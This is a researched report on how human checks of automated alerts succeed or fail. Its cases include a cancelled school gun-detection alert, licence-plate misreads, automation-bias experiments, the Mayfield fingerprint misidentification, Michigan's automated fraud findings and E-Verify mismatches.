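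### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Even a correct check can fail to help anyone. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice, with a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which monitors the school's cameras, flagged him. Armed police made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. He had no weapon.

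The school's principal described the sequence in a letter to families, and Omnilert gave its side to reporters. Put together, the messages went like this:

| Who | What they did | Who heard |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's software | Flagged an object as a gun | Omnilert's reviewers |
| Omnilert's reviewers | Agreed that it looked like a gun and sent on the images | The school system's safety staff |
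| The school system's safety staff | Found no weapon and cancelled the alert | Omnilert's system, which showed the matter as resolved |
| The principal, who had received the alert but did not realise that it had been cancelled | Reported it | The police officer assigned to the school |
| The school's police officer | Asked for support | The local precinct |
| Patrol officers | Came to deal with a person reported to have a weapon | The student |

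The company's reviewers missed the mistake in the image, but the school system's staff caught it. Their cancellation was recorded only in the software, while people kept passing on the alarm. Once the principal had spoken to the school's officer, nobody further along could see the alert's status. The patrol officers also had no reason to ask about it, because they had received a report from a school rather than an automated message. Omnilert maintained that the process had functioned as intended. That may be true of its own part, which ended when the school system marked the alert as resolved.

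ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire, reviews alerts earlier, before they reach police. According to a police report to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026), the system publishes an alert only if the sound is confirmed as a gunshot. Officers receive the alert within 60 seconds of the shot, and in 29 seconds on average, with a short recording they can play. Police never see the alerts that reviewers reject, so nobody has to call anyone back. But if a reviewer mistakes a real shot for a firework, police get no alert.

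In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff reviewed the image before passing it on, but they mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The school system's safety staff caught the mistake, but they were reviewing the alert while the principal was responding to it. If the software had withheld the alert from the principal until the safety staff had finished, the mistake would probably have gone no further.

### Who checks, and who hears the result

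The simplest way to prevent what happened to Green is to name the person who must check. The International Association of Chiefs of Police's 2010 model policy, quoted in Sessions, told officers to verify the plate by eye before a stop, but the quoted passage did not specify which officer. The officer about to make the stop is the best choice because that officer will be closest to the car. A dispatcher or camera crew should also look, but the officer making the stop should read every character from the car whatever anyone else has done. This rarely takes much time. Kim was already waiting for backup, and he acknowledged that double-checking was standard practice where practicable.

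The checker also has to say what the check found and what it was based on. "Plate read from the car", "plate read from the photograph" and "plate not read" are three different results, but they sounded the same on the radio in San Francisco. If Esparza had been required to choose one, he would have had to say "not read". In Sherwood, the honest report would have been "read from the photograph", which would have told colleagues that the officer had seen only the picture the software misread. A mismatch has to end the stop unless officers have evidence of a separate crime, not counting anything the driver did in reaction to the stop. The officer who finds the mismatch should tell everyone who has come to help. In Toledo, the officers who joined Wilson were aiming at a man whose plate Wilson already knew was the wrong one, according to the lawsuit.

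If the alert showed the result of the check, people would not have to depend on hearing the right radio call. Its first line could show whether anyone has checked it, who did so and when, and whether it is still live. An officer would then see "unconfirmed" instead of having to infer it from a colleague's silence. This works only if somebody updates the status. The alert for Amber Newell's car in Wisconsin would still have shown as live, because nobody in Milwaukee had cleared it.

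Cancelling an alert is harder than sending one, because people pass alerts on by phone and in person. Software can notify everyone who received the original message and ask them to acknowledge the cancellation, but it can't notify officers who are responding to a phone call. Whoever passes on an alert therefore has to pass on the cancellation too, and the dispatcher should ask about the alert's status again just before officers arrive.

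Few parents would want a principal to wait for an image review before reporting a possible gunman. The principal can call the police immediately, provided that the dispatcher knows the call began with a camera alert and can reach the people reviewing the image. In Baltimore County, that would have meant giving the dispatcher a phone number for the school system's safety staff, who already knew that the student had no gun.

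## How well people catch machine errors in experiments

Even when people make the required check and pass on the result, some false alerts get through. How many depends on the catch rate and on how many alerts were false to begin with. Let *F* be the number of false alerts and *T* the number of true ones. Let *c* be the catch rate and *r* the wrong-rejection rate, the share of true alerts that a checker rejects by mistake. Then:

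- false-alert share after checking = *F*(1 − *c*) / (*F*(1 − *c*) + *T*(1 − *r*))

The Roseville Police Department counted 1,011 misreads and 416 correct matches. If its checkers never rejected a true alert, the results for different catch rates would be:

| Catch rate | Misreads that get through | False-alert share after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,011 | 71% |
| 50% | 506 | 55% |
| 90% | 101 | 20% |
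| 95% | 51 | 11% |
| 99% | 10 | 2% |

Even if a checker catches half the misreads, most of the remaining alerts are still wrong. Roseville's checkers would have to catch about 98% of misreads to get that share below 5%.

When the reader is more accurate, the same check leaves a smaller share of false alerts. If only one alert in ten were false at the start, catching 95% of the false ones would reduce their share to about 0.6%, compared with 11% in Roseville.

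Wrongly rejecting true alerts hardly affects the share of accepted alerts that are misreads. If Roseville's checkers caught 95% of the misreads but also rejected 10% of the true alerts, that share would rise only from 11% to 12%. But police would ignore about 42 cars whose plates really were on the list. A checker who rejected every alert would catch every misread, so the catch rate means little without the wrong-rejection rate.

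### What a second checker adds

If a dispatcher and an officer each miss 10% of false alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the officer instead copies the dispatcher half the time, both miss 5.5%. Of the 10% the dispatcher misses, the officer accepts half by copying, which is 5% of all false alerts, and misses a tenth of the rest, which is another 0.5%. Of Roseville's 1,011 misreads, a dispatcher working alone would miss 101. Adding an independent officer would reduce that to 10, while adding one who copied half the time would reduce it to 56.

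People who never confer can still make the same mistakes if they look at the same poor evidence. For example, if a fifth of misreads come with blurry photographs, and each checker misses half of those but none of the others, each checker misses 10% of all misreads. Two checkers working separately would both miss a quarter of the blurry ones, which is 5% of all misreads, rather than the 1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

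Researchers have measured how often fingerprint examiners repeat one another's errors by having many of them compare the same prints separately. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out the true source of a print in 8.8% of comparisons. Another examiner would repeat an estimated 19% of those errors, compared with roughly 8.8% if errors were unrelated to the difficulty of the print. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports that 156 examiners wrongly ruled out the true source in 4.2% of their responses and repeated one another's errors of this kind 15% of the time. An independent examiner would therefore catch more than 80% of these errors, which is very useful but less than if errors were unrelated to difficulty.

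### What wrong advice does to a reviewer

Automation bias can make trained people perform far below their usual standard. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

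| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI product was simulated, so these figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how any real product performs in a clinic.

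The effect was smaller in an experiment on face matching, a task closer to police work. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people recruited from German universities to judge whether each of 192 pairs of photographs showed the same man. They judged some pairs without help and the rest with advice from real software that was right about 93% of the time. The advice raised the odds of a correct answer by between 19% and 36%, depending on what the researchers told people about the software's accuracy. Among people told that it was 95% accurate, the odds of a correct answer were 86% lower when its advice was wrong than when it was right.

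The researchers varied the accuracy figure they showed, although the software was always the same. Converting their statistical estimates into percentages for a typical participant and pair gives these approximate results:

| Accuracy that participants were told | Correct when the software was right | Correct when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Not stated | 95% | 80% |

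The last column shows the share of wrong verdicts that people rejected. People rejected more of them when they had not heard that the software was 95% accurate, and they were almost as accurate on the right verdicts. A police force that repeats a vendor's accuracy claim to its dispatchers may therefore make them worse at checking. The early London briefing that called face recognition "100% effective" may have had this effect.

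Some of the fall from 95% to 73% may have causes other than trust. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that people and face recognition software tend to err on the same pairs of faces. The errors of a person checking the software are therefore not fully independent of the software's errors, even when its verdict doesn't influence the person.

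*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had a reason to finish quickly. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four that found none also gave experts such tasks. Dispatchers checking plates may therefore do better than volunteers in a laboratory, though the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work and still followed wrong advice.

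Advice that is often wrong can still be useful if it is easy to check. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched cluttered images for a letter T among Ls while software drew boxes around likely targets. The boxes improved performance even when only half were correct, because participants could see whether a box held a T. Wrong medical advice is harder to check this way. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. A plate check is closer to the letter search if the photograph is sharp.

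Reviewers often don't know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own. Some of the agent's code failed visibly and some contained silent defects. Participants were often very confident while missing the silent defects, because they ran generic tests that could not expose them or misunderstood the results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A department that asks its staff whether the check works may therefore be wrongly reassured. Planting false alerts and counting how many the staff reject would be a better test.

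### When errors are rare

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but the rate tends to fall as errors become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established the effect, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

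People also miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rarer. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when one in ten was. The table applies those rates to 1,000 pairs, assuming the checker rejects no true matches. The last row shows what would happen if rarity had no effect.

| Mismatched pairs | Share missed | Mismatches that get through | False share of accepted pairs |
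|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25% | 125 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 5% |
| 100, if people stayed as alert | 25% | 25 | 3% |

Better software still reduces the number of errors that get through, from 125 to 50, but people catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. A department that measures a high catch rate and then replaces its cameras can't assume the rate will stay the same.

Fingerprint experiments suggest one reason people accept false matches. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (2021), people who saw mostly matching pairs accepted more non-matching ones, but only if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They answered "match" more readily, but their ability to tell the prints apart changed little, so the effect seems to come largely from learning what to expect. Police get this kind of feedback on plate-reader alerts when an officer finds the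 car and reads its plate. *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Dunn, Helm and colleagues, 2022) covers forensic science trainees as well as novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security screeners are also susceptible.

In the fingerprint experiment, people with feedback also made the opposite error, rejecting more true matches when matches were rare. In Roseville, where only 29% of alerts were correct matches, staff may have learned to expect a misread. If a dispatcher wrongly rejected a true alert, it would have been counted as a misread, and nobody would have noticed the mistake unless the car turned up some other way.

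Motivating people to try harder is not a reliable remedy, because the tendency to miss rare errors has persisted in most research on reducing it. Adding planted errors would make errors less rare, but it would also give staff more alerts to check.

### When checking takes time or effort

People also accept more errors when correcting them takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions they believed came from AI when correcting them took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer errors.

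If alert software lets dispatchers accept an alert with one click but makes them type an explanation to reject it, some will accept alerts they doubt. Requiring the same amount of work for either answer would remove that incentive.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In about 7% of assessments, experts correctly judged whether the percentage was above or below 25% but changed to the wrong answer after seeing the AI estimate. This rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though time pressure did make the resulting estimates less accurate. That is mildly encouraging for yes-or-no checks, where the number of errors matters but their size does not. But the comparison rests on only 38 such errors, and Kokje and colleagues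 report that face matching gets worse under time pressure.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Telling people to ignore a machine's answer does not stop it influencing them. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study in which instructions to disregard the software's answer made no difference, and people were still more accurate when it was right. It is safer to withhold the answer until the checker has recorded their own judgement.

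Experiments in which people answer before seeing an AI's advice find that they sometimes abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* used this order for all 560 of its AI-assisted assessments. The experts changed their yes-or-no answer in 67 of them, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong, so seeing the AI's answer made them slightly less accurate on this question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. People switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

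These percentages are not comparable with the radiologists' results, although they look much better. The 7% in the tumour study is 38 switches out of all 560 assessments, most of which may have come with good advice. If the AI had been wrong in 30% of them, as in the mammogram experiment, 38 switches would be 23% of the wrong recommendations. If it had been wrong in 10%, they would be 68%. The count also leaves out people who were already wrong and then saw the AI agree with them. So these studies cannot show how much judging first reduces automation bias.

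Judging first has a drawback if people then reject good advice. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, participants judged 160 pairs of faces, each first alone and then with the software's result. The software made no mistakes on these pairs, and participants had heard that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, yet none equalled its perfect score. Participants who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were more biased towards answering "match" and more overconfident on difficult pairs than those who saw a similarity score, but the two groups were equally accurate.

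The case for having people judge before they see the machine's answer is stronger when the check is easy. A dispatcher could look at the photograph without the software's reading and type in the characters, and the computer would compare them with the list. If the software has misread "7KLM402" as "7KLM407", a dispatcher who types the correct characters exposes the error without having to doubt the software. In the usual procedure, the dispatcher sees "7KLM407" beside the photograph and looks for confirmation. The extra typing takes a few seconds per alert, and a dispatcher who cannot read the plate will discover that before seeing the software's reading.

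### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In 2004, four fingerprint experts wrongly accepted a match that began with a computer search. On 11 March, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI examiner named Green marked seven points on one of the prints where a ridge ends or splits. The computer searched millions of stored prints for similar patterns and returned 20 candidates. Green decided the print belonged to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

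The print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose fingerprints were not in the database. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, published a long investigation of the mistake in 2006. It shows who judged the print and what each of them already knew:

| Who compared the prints | What they already knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Green, FBI examiner | That the computer had proposed 20 candidates | Mayfield |
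| John Massey, retired examiner working for the FBI | Green's conclusion | Mayfield |
| Michael Wieners, head of the FBI unit | Green's and Massey's conclusions | Mayfield |
| Spanish police laboratory | The FBI's conclusion | Not Mayfield |
| Kenneth Moses, expert appointed by the court | The FBI's conclusion | Mayfield |

If four examiners each accepted one false match in ten, and their errors were unrelated, all four would accept only one in 10,000. The investigation explains why the errors in this case were related.

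One reason was that ten of the points Green used had counterparts in similar positions on both men's fingers. As with face searches, the program returns the closest look-alikes even when the true source is missing from the database. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General writes that such a search "is designed to find those prints most likely to confuse an examiner". A member of a fingerprint certification board told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and that all but one had involved a candidate from a computer search.

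Green also let Mayfield's print influence how he read the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's, he revised the type or position of five of his seven original points, bringing them closer to it, though four of the five had originally been right. He eventually charted 15 points of agreement, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's print at all, which the examiners attributed to a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Under the FBI's rule, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled Mayfield out.

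It is less certain that Massey's check failed because he knew Green's verdict. He declined to be interviewed and left no notes, and colleagues described him as someone who would not be swayed. Wieners admitted that his high regard for both men had biased his own review. He also had not had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since becoming head of the unit in 2001, although the unit had completed thousands of identifications. That could reflect excellent work by the examiners or ineffective verification.

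The inspector general did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because Moses, an outsider, had reached the same conclusion as the FBI. But Moses knew the FBI's answer, and he later recalled that finding eight matching points had moved him towards it. His agreement shows that office loyalty wasn't necessary for the error. An examiner who had never heard Mayfield's name might also have made it, since the prints were so similar, but Moses's agreement doesn't show that they would have.

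The Spanish laboratory reported a negative result on 13 April. FBI laboratory staff told colleagues that they were "absolutely confident" in the match without first finding out why the Spanish result was negative. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May, although its investigation had found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks. On 19 May, the day Moses agreed with the FBI, Spanish police reported that the print was Daoud's. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks. In both this case and Brandon Upchurch's account of his arrest in Toledo, a check gave the right answer and the people who heard it went ahead anyway.

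### Blind verification since Mayfield

In blind verification, an examiner repeats a comparison without knowing what the previous examiner concluded. The FBI had not used it before the Mayfield error. By 2011, the FBI had introduced two safeguards, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011).

Examiners had to finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at anyone's known prints. If they noticed something new during the comparison, they had to mark it on a separate photograph. A reviewer could then see which points they had found in the crime-scene print alone and which they had noticed only after seeing a suspect's print.

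The laboratory also required blind verification whenever a case rested on a single identified print. A supervisor gave an examiner on another team an unmarked photograph, without the computer's search screens. The laboratory also sent some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, so that the second examiner could not assume a colleague had found a match. Examiners told the investigators that they could not guess the earlier answer. Everyone interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had been almost unheard of in 2004.

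The FBI then blindly re-examined 174 older identifications that, like Mayfield's, rested on one print and a computer search, and confirmed all of them. By the rule of three, the true rate of disagreement in such cases was probably below 1.7%. That is reassuring, but a second examiner at the same laboratory can show only that two people agree. If both mistook a look-alike print for a match, the identification would still count as confirmed.

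Researchers running controlled tests know whose prints they are using, so they can check the examiners' answers. *False positives rare from fingerprint examiners* (2011) reports that five examiners wrongly matched prints from different people, an error rate of 0.1%. Other participants given the same pairs caught all of these errors. In the 2025 study of 156 examiners, the rate was 0.2%. One person made most of the errors, and again nobody repeated them. The study used pairs from searches of the FBI's newer and larger database, which can find closer look-alikes, and found no increase in false matches. Both studies support blind verification, but they contained too few false matches to show how often two examiners would both be fooled by a print as close as Mayfield's.

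Verification cannot recover a match that the computer never proposes. In a test reported by CSAFE (2025), a US forensic research centre, examiners made no false matches and missed only two true ones when the computer had listed the right candidate. Yet they concluded that 41% of the prints had no match in the database, although the source of every print was there. In nearly all of those cases, the computer must have failed to list the right candidate, leaving a second examiner no match to check. Similarly, a dispatcher gets no alert about a stolen car if the software misreads its plate.

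The most direct evidence that knowing an earlier verdict affects the next one comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a study of real casework, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 5% of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 21%. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study could not show that blind examiners were right more often, and some of their disagreements may have been new mistakes.

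Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification because it makes one opinion look like two. They discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners wrongly matched bullets from different guns in about 19% of the difficult comparisons. One of the examiners who made this mistake asked a colleague to verify the result, and the colleague, who knew the original answer, agreed without any discussion.

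They also criticise the wording of leads from the US national ballistics database, which resembles that of many police rules for plate-reader alerts. Each lead reaches the laboratory with the instruction that it "must be confirmed by a trained firearms examiner". The examiner therefore knows both the computer's answer and the expected reply. A neutral request would supply the two cartridge cases and ask whether the same gun fired them, without mentioning a lead.

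## Flags in benefit, employment and citizenship records

An office that suspects a claimant of fraud, or a voter of not being a citizen, can usually take weeks to check, while an officer who gets a plate-reader alert may have only minutes. If haste were the main reason that checks fail, offices should do far better than patrol officers. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Michigan, where the state reviewed more than 60,000 findings of benefit fraud and counted how many it could no longer defend.

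### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Until August 2015, the software could accuse a claimant of fraud, decide the case and start collecting the money without any person taking part. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the sequence:

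1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages that employers reported, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account. Online claimants had 10 days to answer and the others had 14.
3. If no answer came, the agency's rules, known as logic trees, produced a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers did the same, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose.
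4. MiDAS sent notices that demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted tax refunds, and after that the agency garnished wages.

The software could not distinguish lies from mistakes, and sometimes the agency's own arithmetic created a discrepancy even when the claimant had made no mistake. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but claimants drew benefits by the week. When weekly figures were missing, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose a carpenter earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, those wages come to $600 a week, so the carpenter appears to have worked throughout the claim.

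One of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. The agency put the overpayment at exactly $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824. An examiner who checked the sums would have found nothing wrong with them. (Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the method and doesn't prove that she was innocent.)

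### What the state found when it looked again

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and then re-examined the old ones. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count for the 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed:

| Who reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approx.) |
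|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The software first, then an investigator for review or action | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

(The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

Of the cases that staff handled, 44% were wrong, compared with 85% of those they did not. Few other agencies have published anything so close to a direct test of human review, but the cases were not randomly assigned. If both groups had started with the same mix of good and bad flags, staff would have had to reject about 86% of the bad ones to produce this difference. However, the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger from the start, and the published data cannot separate this effect from the effect of staff review. The data also omit flags that staff dismissed at the time,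 so the share of bad flags they caught is unknown.

According to the agency, most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases the flag had correctly identified an overpayment, but the fraud finding, which carried the penalty, was wrong.

### What the staff had in front of them

Examiners who decided cases themselves used the same logic trees as the software, and those rules required a finding of fraud if a claimant had not answered the questionnaire. For this reason, the district court treated the distinction between human and automatic decisions as largely irrelevant.

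The staff also worked from the same figures. The agency's interim count, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and gives reasons for the 6,872 reversals among them. In 72%, the original finding relied on averaging wages, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information that cleared the claimant had arrived after the decision and was already on file. Looking at the file longer would not have helped the examiner in most of these cases, because the file contained a false premise. Someone had to ask the employer or the claimant which weeks the person had worked.

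Source documentation for cases transferred from the old computer system was "often no longer available", according to a May 2014 consultant's report quoted in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation. Replies that claimants faxed went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read. In one such case, a judge threw out the fraud finding because the software had never processed the form the claimant sent in.

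"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. The case logs name the person who took each step, or show the word "batch" if the software took it. In both of Cole's cases an employee opened the file, and then "batch" moved it from pending to closed within seconds. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but her log shows "batch" beside the decisive steps, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the state's review sorted cases in the same way as that witness, some of the 22,589 got no human judgement at all, and the 44% understates what careful people could have done. (European rules on automated decisions face a similar difficulty in defining a human decision.)

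Employees' names appear beside nearly every step in Michelle Davison's case, but their work did not protect her either. The agency posted her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. In December 2014 she phoned and gave her new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. She says she learned of the finding when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. She appealed late and won in 2017.

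The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, advised against relying purely on the software. They wanted the system to recommend a decision and an examiner to review it. They also proposed that an examiner who disagreed with the system would need a manager's approval, while one who agreed would not. Elsewhere they urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". The opinion does not record whether the agency adopted the manager rule. Such a rule makes it easier for examiners to accept the system's answer than to reject it, which is a reason to avoid it when designing a review step.

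The agency's spokesman blamed inaccurate information from employers and said federal rules on timeliness meant the agency "can't wait forever", according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. Employers' quarterly figures were a large part of the problem, but lack of time was not. An examiner opened the file on the lead plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, in May 2014, and the fraud finding came more than a year later. In the meantime, her questionnaire sat in an online account that she had little reason to check because she no longer claimed benefits.

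The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in a 2021 opinion in the same case that the agency's director turned off automatic decisions after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often.

### Asking the person

Claimants usually know things that the file doesn't contain, such as which weeks they worked. That makes the person whom a system has flagged a source of independent evidence, though not a disinterested one, which is why a pay slip is worth more than a denial. American law has recognised this since 1988. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, when agencies compare federal records by computer and find a discrepancy, they may not cut, suspend or finally refuse someone's benefit because of it until they have done the following:

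1. Verified the information independently. For income or assets, this means confirming the amount, whether the person really had access to the money, and when.
2. Sent the person a notice of what they found and of the chance to contest it.
3. Waited until the deadline for a reply has passed. This is 30 days if the programme has no deadline of its own.

An agency can skip the verification for some simple data, such as the amount of a benefit that another agency has paid, if its data integrity board is highly confident that the data are accurate. It can also act sooner if public health or safety is at risk. The Act probably did not apply to MiDAS, which compared state claims with reports from employers, but confirming *when* a claimant had the income would have exposed the averaged wages.

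The order of verification and contact also matters, because an agency that verifies first writes only to people about whom it still has doubts and can tell them what the evidence is. Michigan's questionnaire gave no facts about the suspected fraud and did not warn people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

A flagged person's silence is evidence against them only if they received and understood the notice. In a hypothetical case, 100 people are flagged, half of them wrongly, and 90% of the wrongly flagged people who see the notice reply, while nobody else does. If everyone sees the notice, 55 people stay silent, and five of them (9%) were wrongly flagged. If only 30% see it, about 86 stay silent, and 42% of them were wrongly flagged. An office that treats silence as confirmation of the flag would therefore have an error rate nearly five times as high in the second case.

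The same weakness affects appeals. Claimants resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings, about 7%, by appealing. They did not appeal the other 62,784, and the state later reversed about 70% of those. The formal protections were generous. In 2023, a federal appeals court held two agency supervisors immune from the lawsuit because the four remaining plaintiffs had each received a questionnaire, two notices, 30 days to protest and several levels of appeal before losing any money. The opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), found that no earlier case had clearly forbidden the notices, without deciding whether they were constitutional.

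Trained staff in Michigan now investigate every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). A later state law forbids fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) announced that it had agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly pursued.

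### E-Verify: eight days to contest

E-Verify is the federal system that employers use to check whether new employees may work in the United States. The employer enters details from the hiring form, and the system compares them with Social Security and Homeland Security records. If the details don't match the records, the result is a "tentative nonconfirmation", or mismatch. According to the E-Verify website, a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the employee lacks permission to work.

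The steps after a mismatch resemble the 1988 Act's notice and chance to contest, but the timetable is shorter and nobody verifies the mismatch first. Hahn (2025) describes them in *Statement of Jessie Hahn*, her testimony to Congress as a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center, which opposes expanding the system. The employer has to tell the worker, who then has eight business days to contact the right agency, often in person. The employer may not dismiss the worker while a contest is pending. If the mismatch remains unresolved, the system issues a final nonconfirmation, and the employer must dismiss the worker or risk a penalty.

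The most detailed figures, from the fiscal year 2017, come from Forum Together, an immigration advocacy group that cites government statistics:

| Outcome in fiscal 2017 | Cases |
|---|---|
| All checks | 34,853,666 |
| Mismatches | 383,390 |
| Worker contested and won | 52,280 |
| Worker contested and lost | 3,485 |
| Not contested, or never resolved | 324,149 |

(The outcomes fall about 3,500 short of the number of mismatches.)

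Workers who contested a mismatch and got an answer won 94% of the time. That can't be the error rate for all flagged workers, because people without permission to work have little reason to contest a mismatch. Westat, a research company that evaluated the system in 2012, estimated that 6% of final nonconfirmations went to people who were allowed to work. If that share also held for the other 324,149 workers flagged in 2017, about 19,000 of them were eligible. The process would then have cleared roughly 73% of the eligible workers it flagged (52,280 of about 71,000).

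This is a rough estimate. Hahn argues that the 6% is too low, in part because it comes from a model in which 70% of workers are properly told about their mismatch, while many employers never tell them. At 12%, the number of eligible workers who lose out would double to about 39,000, and the share cleared would fall to 57%. However, Hahn accepts that the rate of mistaken mismatches has dropped since 2012, and some unresolved cases may not have ended in dismissal.

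Official summaries can leave out this uncertainty. The Associated Press' *What is E-Verify, which is used to vet employment eligibility?* reports that the system ran 43.5 million checks in fiscal 2024 and confirmed 98.3% automatically, while about 1.5% "were found not to be work-authorized". That would be around 650,000 people. If the 2017 pattern still holds, almost none of them contested the result, and nobody established whether the rest were eligible.

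Contesting a mismatch takes effort even for workers who win. In 2012, more than a third of contested cases took longer than eight business days to resolve, according to Hahn, and a worker who receives a wrong final nonconfirmation has no formal appeal. According to E-Verify (2025), an error affecting cases referred between 9 April and 5 May may have caused some people to receive a final nonconfirmation after they had gone to a Social Security office to resolve the mismatch. *E‑Verify Alert Regarding Mismatch Case Issue* (2025), from the immigration lawyers' association AILA, reports that the government told employers not to dismiss anyone because of those results.

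In 2008 data that Hahn cites, 3.2% of naturalised citizens got a mistaken mismatch, compared with 0.1% of citizens born in the country. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their records may never be updated to show the change.

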